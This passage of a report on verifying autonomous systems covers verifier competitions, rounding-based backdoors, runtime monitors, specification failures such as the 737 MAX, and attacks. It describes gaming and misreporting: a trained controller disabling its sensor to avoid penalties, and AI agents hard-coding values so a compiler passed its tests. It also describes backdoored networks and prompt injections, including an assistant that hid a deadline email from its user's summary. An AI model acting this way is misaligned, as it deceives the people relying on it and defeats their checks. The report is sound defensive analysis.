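| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came within two percentage points of a tool that rests on years of research.

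Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. The worst, an early prototype called Agate, gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers can't catch every error, because nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. They accept a claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one image-labelling benchmark, a tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so a false one would probably have gone unnoticed. Some benchmarks have known answers, including one made from logic puzzles encoded as networks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof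 that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

The 94% also depends on which problems the benchmarks contain. The network with 138 million parameters accounts for 18 instances, in some of which only a single pixel may change. The networks in Act's benchmark are vision transformers, a common design in modern image recognition, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make them verifiable. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. On a benchmark of traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them by finding altered images that the networks mislabelled.

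Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy. One of the best such networks, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, labels only 57% of unaltered test images correctly. When each pixel may change by up to 8 levels out of 255, α,β-CROWN can prove the network both correct and robust on 35% of them. A network trained for changes of up to 2 levels labels 84% of unaltered images correctly and is provably correct and robust on 66%. These figures are too low for a car, and the proofs would still cover only images close to ones that people have already labelled.

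Verification does much better on controllers with few inputs. One benchmark covers the stability of a neural controller for a small drone whose state is described by six numbers, and two tools settled all 80 instances. Another covers control tasks with two to six variables and requires the property to hold over the whole bounded range of states instead of a small region around one example. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving the property in half and finding counterexamples in the other half.

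The competition also included a way to state properties of a camera system. One network generates an image of a vehicle from a given distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the input distance. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 and refuting 12. The generator gives "a vehicle 20 m ahead" a formal meaning, namely any image it produces for 20 m. But a theorem about a real car would need the assumption that real camera images look like the generator's, which nobody has proved.

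### Rounding, and the network that actually runs

Most verifiers prove theorems about an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32 bits. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process together, and the order may vary from one run to the next.

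Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the one above. The network works normally when a sum gives one result, labeling 98.11% of test images correctly, but when the sum gives the other result, hidden connections switch the labels and accuracy falls to 0.11%. With one version of the attack, the same network on the same graphics processor mislabeled almost every image when it received them one at a time, but worked normally with batches of ten.

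Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the tampered networks. Every verifier missed the backdoor that depends on 32-bit or 64-bit precision, so each declared some images safe that the running network would mislabel. All eight caught the easiest version of the backdoor that depends on the order of addition, four missed a harder version, and all eight missed the hardest. The hardest version could activate in principle but did not in any setting the researchers tried. They conclude that a verifier must account for the deployed system, including its precision and order of operations. In program-proof terms, the running system's arithmetic is part of the trusted computing base.

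The demonstration needs somebody to tamper with the weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks fail in this way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases and provides a partial remedy. Murray works with a quick kind of check. The margin is the gap between the network's score for its chosen label and the score for the runner-up. If the margin can't change by more than *L* for each unit of change in the input, then the label is safe from every change of size ε whenever

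margin > *L* × ε

Murray searched for altered images that would refute this check on three normally trained networks at the usual values of ε, and found none. He then tampered with the digit-reading network by adding a million to every output of one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. The two steps cancel almost perfectly with exact numbers, but rounding leaves errors about a million times larger than before. The check still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those approvals. On a similarly tampered network that recognises objects, the search refuted 7.9% of the approvals.

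Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region and requires a margin large enough to cover that as well. The new check rejects every image that the search had refuted, and on most of the networks it approves only slightly fewer images than the old one. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that carries out the check is unverified Python. The method covers fairly simple networks and assumes standard rounding, so it closes only part of the gap that Szász and colleagues identified. They mention the alternative of running networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can bound the rounding error.

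### Guarding a component that nobody can prove

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and limit the harm it can do. They add a runtime monitor, a simple program that watches the running system and hands control to a backup when the system is about to break a limit. If engineers have proved the backup safe, they can then prove the network, monitor and backup safe together without assuming anything about the network.

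Suppose a neural network drives the car from the earlier example, and the backup is the proved braking program. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates whether the car could still stop before the nearest reported obstacle if the network accelerated as hard as possible until the next check. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², by the next check it could be moving at 15.3 m/s and be 1.5 m further on. If the monitor then cut the throttle and ordered full braking, the car would cover 7.7 m during the half-second response and 14.6 m while braking, for a total of 23.8 m. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control if the obstacle is 30 m away, but brakes if it is 23 m away.

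The proof uses an invariant, "braking now would stop the car in time", and does not require inspecting the network's weights. The invariant holds when the car is parked. At every check, the monitor lets the network continue only if the invariant will still hold at the next check, whatever the network does in between. Otherwise the backup brakes, and by the invariant it stops the car in time. So the invariant always holds, provided that new obstacles appear in the reports while the car still has room to stop.

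That condition about the reports is the weak point. If a neural network also produces them, the monitor guards against bad driving decisions but not against the network's failure to detect a pedestrian. Engineers could give the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, but would then have to justify their assumptions about radar. A monitor also needs a backup that is safe in every situation where it might take over. A car can stop, at the risk of being hit from behind, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. A very cautious monitor will also keep interrupting a network that is driving well.

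### Guaranteed safe AI and the world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The world model corresponds to E in Jackson and Zave's formula for the turnstile, and the specification corresponds to R. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this scheme to systems far too complicated to model by hand, and expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs.

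The main test of the scheme is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that specifications may be about probabilities. For example, a specification might limit the chance that an AI's plan causes harm, compared with doing nothing. The proof may be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves an error *x* at every step. Then *x*² falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the error must shrink towards zero. Here *x*² is the certificate, and checking it takes one line of algebra. For a complicated neural controller, another neural network can learn a suitable quantity, and a small trusted program can check it.

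The world model may be wrong, for example by assuming that the road is dry when it is wet. A more powerful AI makes this problem worse, because its actions may take the system outside the conditions the modellers considered.

Proponents reply that a world model can include uncertainty, both where people know the probabilities and where they don't, so it doesn't have to give a single description. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare observations with the model while the system runs and raise an alarm when they don't match. People would also concentrate on auditing the specification and the assumptions, since a machine can check the proof.

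This reply works for uncertainties that people have thought of, but only partly for the rest. In the car example, it also makes the car safer but slower. Instead of assuming that the road allows braking at 8 m/s², the engineers could assume only that it allows at least 4 m/s², which covers wet roads. With the same sensor, which reports obstacles at 35 m, the car can then guarantee to stop only if it keeps below 14.8 m/s (53 km/h) instead of 20 m/s. To cover ice that allows only 1 m/s², it would have to keep below 7.9 m/s (28 km/h). Monitoring could recover some of the speed, because the car could measure its grip whenever it brakes gently and slow down only when the road is slippery. But monitoring would give no warning of a sudden patch of ice, and neither assuming less grip nor monitoring it helps if the engineers left out something else, such as an obstacle that moves towards the car.

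### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally planned to test the scheme on physical systems. In its first thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

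In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon do most of what the specialised systems were for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, though existing projects, such as one on medicine supply chains, could finish.

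ARIA changed the programme's direction because AI had advanced faster than it expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, according to the revised thesis of May 2026. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software and hardware that attackers can't break into. ARIA also says that high-risk AI has become openly available, which it had hoped might not happen.

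Neither reason is that the mathematics failed. But cybersecurity is also where proof was already strongest. Ammann points to HACMS, in which components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can produce proofs for production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. These projects may well succeed without showing whether a world model can be good enough to guarantee how a learned controller will behave on a real road or power grid. Ammann still wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

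## The case that specifications and assumptions are the harder problem

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

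*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the warning system's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of a formal specification too.

Designers work from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that matters to them. They write the specification and the program in the model's terms, and a proof shows that the two agree. The proof does not compare the model with the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" rather than correctness. The world models of guaranteed safe AI have the same problem on a larger scale.

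Smith uses an order for refrigerators to show how much a specification leaves out. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a volume of half a cubic metre and a power draw of at most 200 watts. A cold plastic bag could meet these requirements, as could a machine that flings objects across the kitchen when the door opens. A customer could also put a running toaster inside a working refrigerator and complain that it violates the temperature requirement. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof checker lacks.

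The doubt is older than Smith's paper. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began a critique of program verification with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition. In 2015, Russell and colleagues described it as a common observation that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, went further in a 2020 column, which the blogger egdaylight links to Smith's argument. She wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In such an accident, every component can work as its designers intended. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had conceded something similar in 1996, when he said that the world did not suffer much from the problem his field had set out to solve.

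The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is a weak counterexample to Leveson's claim. Its failures came from programming errors, but an earlier model, the Therac-20, had contained the same errors, and its hardware kept them from hurting anyone. A better reason for caution is that makers of aircraft and medical devices already work hard to remove coding errors, so the accidents that remain will tend to come from requirements. That doesn't show that coding errors would be rare or harmless if engineers stopped looking for them.

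### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and their housings push the nose up when the plane is already flying nose-high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes its original logic. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and a single sensor reported an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) above a threshold. It then turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

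On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. On the next flight, the crew struggled with the controls for 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they understood the problem and cut off the electric trim. They landed safely in Jakarta, and a different crew flew the plane the next morning.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs this last flight. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up and MCAS acted again, a cycle that occurred more than 20 times. The captain then gave control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to counter MCAS. The force needed to hold the nose up passed 100 pounds, and the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

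The recorded behaviour matches the design, so the software appears to have done what its requirements said. The sensor reading was above the threshold, the flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand, and the pauses between activations lasted about five seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the plane, FAA (2022), lists the main safety issues, and the first three were all features of the design: the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

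Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure may occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated that the fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each plane, so there had been one failure in about a million sensor-hours. That rate is a tenth of the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one, though a single failure is weak evidence for a rate.

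The classification depended on how pilots would react, and here Boeing followed FAA guidance.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Pilots respond within 3 seconds | The captain pulled back on the column within 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after 10 seconds, and after 8 seconds the second time |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one, because pilots cancel each of them | The first officer cancelled only part of each movement, and the rest added up |
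| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it | One crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the other never did |

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the real planes, the same bad reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots. An international panel also questioned the assumption that pilots notice a problem within one second and act within three, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

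MCAS had also become more powerful during development. Boeing originally let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6° per activation, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests at low speed. Moving the stabiliser to its nose-down limit of 4.2° would have taken seven uncorrected activations before the change, but took only two afterwards. KNKT found that the simulator tests never covered the full 2.5°. According to NTSB, Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the classification.

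Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The crew did cut off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down when they did so. They later seem to have switched the trim back on, and MCAS acted again. Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB disagreed, arguing in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if that is right, the design relied on crews doing something that two of three crews did not manage.

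More verification of the code would not have prevented either Boeing 737 MAX crash. A proof that MCAS met its specification would have covered every possible sensor reading, including false ones. It would have confirmed that the software pushes the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading is falsely high.

### Hazard analysis, applied to a pool cover

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe requirements before anyone writes the code. It starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Older methods start from parts that might break, so they can miss accidents in which nothing breaks.

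Suppose a company wants to sell a pool cover that closes by itself to keep the heat in. The pool is 12 m long, and the cover takes 60 seconds to close. A sensor in the water detects movement. The draft specification has one rule: the cover shall start closing when the sensor has reported no movement for five minutes. A programmer could implement this rule and prove the program correct in an afternoon.

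The analysts first name the loss, a drowning, and the hazard that leads to it, the cover closing over a person in the water. They then draw the control loop, in which the controller sends commands to the motor, the motor moves the cover, and the sensor reports back. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation that draws on Leveson's work, adds the process model, which many diagrams omit. This is the controller's internal record of the state of whatever it controls, and accidents often happen when the record is wrong. The pool cover's process model has one entry, which is either "occupied" or "empty".

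Next the analysts take each command and go through four ways in which it could be hazardous.

| Type of hazardous command | Example for the pool cover |
| --- | --- |
| A necessary command is missing | A child jumps in while the cover is closing, and the controller doesn't order a stop |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The cover starts to close over a swimmer who is floating still |
| The command comes too early or too late | The controller orders a stop after the cover has passed over the child |
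| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The cover stops halfway, and a toddler walks onto it |

Finally they look for causes and write new requirements. The controller records the pool as empty when nothing moves, so the draft rule doesn't protect a swimmer who is floating unconscious. The company could require a camera above the pool to confirm that nobody is in it, or require someone to press a button while looking at the water. To protect the child who jumps in, the controller must keep checking while the cover closes. The cover travels at 0.2 m/s, so if it stops within half a second of a report, it will move at most 10 cm further.

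Engineers also analyse hazards in this way for real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where a collision could at worst cause an explosion. Because of the hazards, the team concentrated on one requirement, that a drone must retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal.

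Analysts use the four types of hazardous command to come up with questions, but their answers depend on what they know. Boeing had identified unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard but underestimated how serious it was, and a longer list of hazards wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

### Contradictory and empty requirements

A computer can find some errors in a set of requirements before a program exists. Suppose the pool company adds two rules:

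- Whenever the air is below 5 °C and the cover is open, the cover shall be closing.
- Whenever the sensor reports movement, the cover shall not be closing.

If someone swims on a cold morning, the temperature rule requires the cover to close and the movement rule forbids it. A program called a solver can find this conflict by searching for a situation in which the controller has no permitted action. Checking only that the two rules can hold together would miss the conflict, because they do on any warm day.

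A requirement can also be true without constraining what the program does. Suppose the moving cover makes waves, so the designers have the controller ignore the sensor while the motor runs. Another requirement is that the controller must stop the cover within half a second if it registers movement while the cover is closing. Any program that ignores the sensor this way satisfies the requirement, because it never registers movement while the cover is closing. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. An engineer can check for this by replacing "stop the cover" with "speed up the cover" and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original requirement gives no protection.

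Assumptions need the same check. If the assumptions in φ contradict each other, any statement follows from them, just as Fermat's theorem followed from a contradiction in Lean, so a proof of ψ from those assumptions doesn't show that ψ holds.

These checks are cheap and automatic, but they only compare formal statements with one another. The rules for MCAS were neither contradictory nor vacuous.

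### Simulation and monitoring in use

A simulation lets people see what a specification leads to, often including things they don't want. But engineers build simulations from models too, so, as Smith points out, a simulation tests the program against the model without showing whether the model fits the world. If the designers forget the moon, the simulation will omit it too. Boeing's simulator tests had this fault, because pilots faced a moving stabiliser without the other alarms.

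Tests on real hardware can reveal what a simulation left out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as where the arm should touch the debris and how hard, in a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic. They proved some properties in advance and used runtime monitors to check others. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical arm.

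Monitors can also check whether φ still holds once a system is in service. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and their readings on the Lion Air plane differed by about 21° from the take-off run onwards. A monitor that compared them would have detected the fault before MCAS first acted. With only two sensors, it couldn't have identified the faulty one, but it could have disabled MCAS and warned the crew. Boeing had intended the plane to display an alert when the sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on planes with an optional indicator, which Lion Air's plane did not have.

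Assumptions about people are harder to monitor. A computer can measure how long a pilot takes to respond, but by then the pilot is already dealing with the emergency.

### Rewards as specifications

Engineers often train a controller instead of writing its rules. They choose a reward, which is a formula that scores each outcome, and training adjusts the controller until its behaviour scores well. The reward is a specification and, like any other, can have gaps.

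Suppose the pool company trains its controller with a reward of one point for every hour that the pool is covered, minus 1,000 points each time the sensor reports movement while the cover is closing. Suppose also that the controller can restart the sensor, which then reports nothing for 90 seconds, and that the cover takes 60 seconds to close. A controller that always restarts the sensor just before closing the cover will never lose a point, even if someone is in the water. Hardly any programmer would write such a program, because a programmer knows what the penalty is for. Training selects only for the score, so it will favour this behaviour if the controller ever tries it.

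Closing one gap in a specification may leave a similar one open. Smith describes a program that must take a number C and find numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The designer rules out 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Each answer satisfies the specification at the time. A system that searches harder is more likely to find the next gap, so a reward that worked for a weak system may fail for a stronger one.

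A real example is the C compiler with hard-coded values that AI agents built for Anthropic in 2026, although its objective was a test suite rather than a training reward.

### Shorter specifications, proof attempts and AI

Advocates of proof reply that a specification is usually shorter than the program, and so easier for people to check. seL4 is an example, and few of the bugs in the verified distributed systems were in specifications. This is a good argument when a specification describes what a program does with its own data. It is weaker for MCAS. The main rule of MCAS fits in a sentence, but to see what was wrong with it, a reader had to know how often the sensor fails and how pilots behave when several alarms go off together.

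They also argue that attempting a proof exposes hidden assumptions. Smith agrees that it is very useful, because it forces designers to spell out their model and reveals many simple errors. Attempting a proof could have helped Boeing. KNKT found that Boeing did not update its written safety assessment of the stabiliser when it raised the limit from 0.6° to 2.5°, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. A machine-checked safety argument that relied on the 0.6° limit would have failed as soon as somebody changed the limit.

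But the engineers could have repaired that argument by assuming that pilots respond within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.81° in that time, whatever its upper limit, so the new proof might well have succeeded. The whole industry used this assumption with the FAA's approval, and Boeing had not hidden it, but it was wrong for these crews.

AI may help more, because it can draft specifications and look for what they omit. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using large AI models to extract requirements from ordinary documents, translate them into formal terms and point out missing assumptions. They say engineers should check that each draft is well formed, can be satisfied, traces back to a requirement of the whole system, and fits the system's observed behaviour.

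MCAS would probably have passed all but the last of these checks. Its rules were consistent and traced back to a real requirement about how the plane handles. Observation could have exposed the error, but only if somebody had watched crews deal with an unexpected sensor fault.

Unlike mathematicians, designers often have no precise statement to compare a draft with, so AI may be more valuable for criticizing specifications than for writing them. With little effort, designers can use a model to examine what would happen if each input to a system were false. Boeing's "major" classification meant it did not have to do this formally for MCAS. Using a model could have brought up the question, and perhaps drawn attention to the 25 earlier cases in which a 737's stick shaker had gone off during or soon after take-off, mostly because of sensor faults.

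Only studies of pilots could show what pilots would do next. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. In 2019, after both crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots would respond, and make manufacturers use them.

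## The case for designing against an attacker

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX depended on how often a sensor fails by chance. That rate is useful only if nobody is trying to make the sensor fail. Security researchers assume that somebody is, so for them a low rate of chance failures is not enough to show that a system is safe.

Suppose that one input in a billion makes a system fail. If engineers try *N* = 1,000,000 inputs at random, the chance that they find the fault is

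1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The system will almost certainly pass. It may also run for years without trouble, since even at ten inputs a second a bad one would arrive only about once in three years. But an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. Someone who can study the program may find the bad input in an afternoon and then send it to every copy of the system.

Engineers often guard against rare faults by installing a spare. If each of two sensors gives a false reading in one hour out of a million, and the faults are independent, both will give false readings in the same hour only once in 10¹² hours. This calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can probably deceive a second sensor of the same type in the same way as the first. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) contrast the random, independent failures that safety engineers traditionally plan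 for with an informed adversary who can drive a system into its failure modes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should judge a defence by the strongest attack anyone can mount on it, assuming that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. A defence may still rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as ciphers do, but that amount must be more than a cluster of graphics processors can do in a day.

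### Ways into an autonomous system

Attackers can reach an autonomous system through its software and networks, its sensors, its training data, or the text and images that it reads.

The best-known attack through a network took place in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through a communications port left open by mistake. A *Wired* magazine reporter was driving the car on a highway. The researchers changed the air conditioning, the radio and the wipers, then disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl. According to findings of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reproduced in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, *Wired* also described effects on the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition.

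The industry had been warned several years earlier. In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that the internal networks of a car they studied were all connected, so an intruder who reached one of its computers could replace the software on any other. The next year they broke in four ways without touching the car, including one that used a music disc. The braking theorem at the start of this report has the same weakness. It assumes that only the braking program can control the brakes, and that assumption is not listed in φ.

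Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles two days after the *Wired* article appeared. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) reports that the company acted under government pressure. The mobile network Sprint blocked access to the open port, but updating the cars took much longer. About 75% of the vehicles had been repaired by April 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

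NHTSA's investigators also looked for malicious attacks. They found 30 reports from owners who suspected one, 26 of them made after the article, but confirmed none. The researchers had shown that anyone with their skills who wanted to cause harm could do so, but an engineer who judged the Jeep only by harm already done would have found no problem.

In a well-documented case of sensor deception, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys took a yacht off course in the Mediterranean in 2013, with the owner's permission, by broadcasting counterfeit GPS signals. The yacht's instruments showed a straight course while it turned.

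Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated an attack through training data in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a network that recognised US traffic signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal this fault, because the sticker doesn't appear in them.

Hidden instructions are a newer problem that affects agents built on language models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, instructed the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeyed, and the summary looked normal. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams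 broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### HACMS, a test of proof against professional attackers

DARPA began its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) in 2012 to test whether mathematical proof could keep attackers out of a vehicle's software. Its main test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

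DARPA gave a Red Team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of the quadcopter in flight and locked out the legitimate operator.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, and after 16 months it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the whole system:

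- The software is memory-safe, which rules out many common attacks that make a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't.
- The quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

The Red Team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in. Comparing this result with the earlier takeover overstates what proof contributed, because the original quadcopter had almost no security. Requiring credentials would probably have stopped that takeover even without a proof.

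The next test provides better evidence. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program, since few real vehicles will run only verified software. The Red Team received full control of the Linux partition, but in six weeks it could not get out of that partition or disturb the flight. When it attacked from there during a flight, it destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. The seL4 team had proved that the kernel can keep partitions separate, and skilled attackers tried to refute that theorem and failed.

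Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In a later flight, attacks from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

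HACMS covered a limited range of attacks. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out physical attacks. The proof about valid messages applies only to messages that arrive, so it doesn't protect against jamming. The final version also had a verified monitor that kept the aircraft inside a permitted area, but such a monitor needs accurate position data, and false GPS signals like those in the yacht experiment could make that data wrong. The aircraft could also fly without its camera program, whereas a self-driving car that lost its cameras would have to stop. If an attacker caused the car's cameras to produce misleading data, isolating the rest of the software would not correct it.

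### Why language models follow hidden instructions

Hidden instructions resemble an older problem in computer security called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form that expects a name or an address. If the website pastes that text into a larger command, the database carries out the attacker's part too. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

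*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix isn't available for language models. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts what comes next. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all go into that sequence, called the prompt. Nothing in the model's design keeps them apart, and almost any sentence can serve as an instruction. If a job applicant hides the words "approve this CV for interview" in a CV, a model scoring it may approve it.

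Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or add a second model to look for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none sets a firm boundary. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use.

### How defences fare against persistent attackers

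Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against hidden instructions and others against users who try to obtain forbidden material. The original papers for most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that refined an attack according to the model's responses, and more than 500 people also attempted attacks in an online contest. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. One defence adds markers to the prompt, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

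Training a model on known attacks didn't solve the problem either, and collecting more may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

Success rates look much lower in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But these rates are per attempt, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Competitors succeeded at least once against every model. They could also see the preceding conversation, which few real attackers could, so the results are better evidence of how vulnerable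 the models were than of how often attacks happen.

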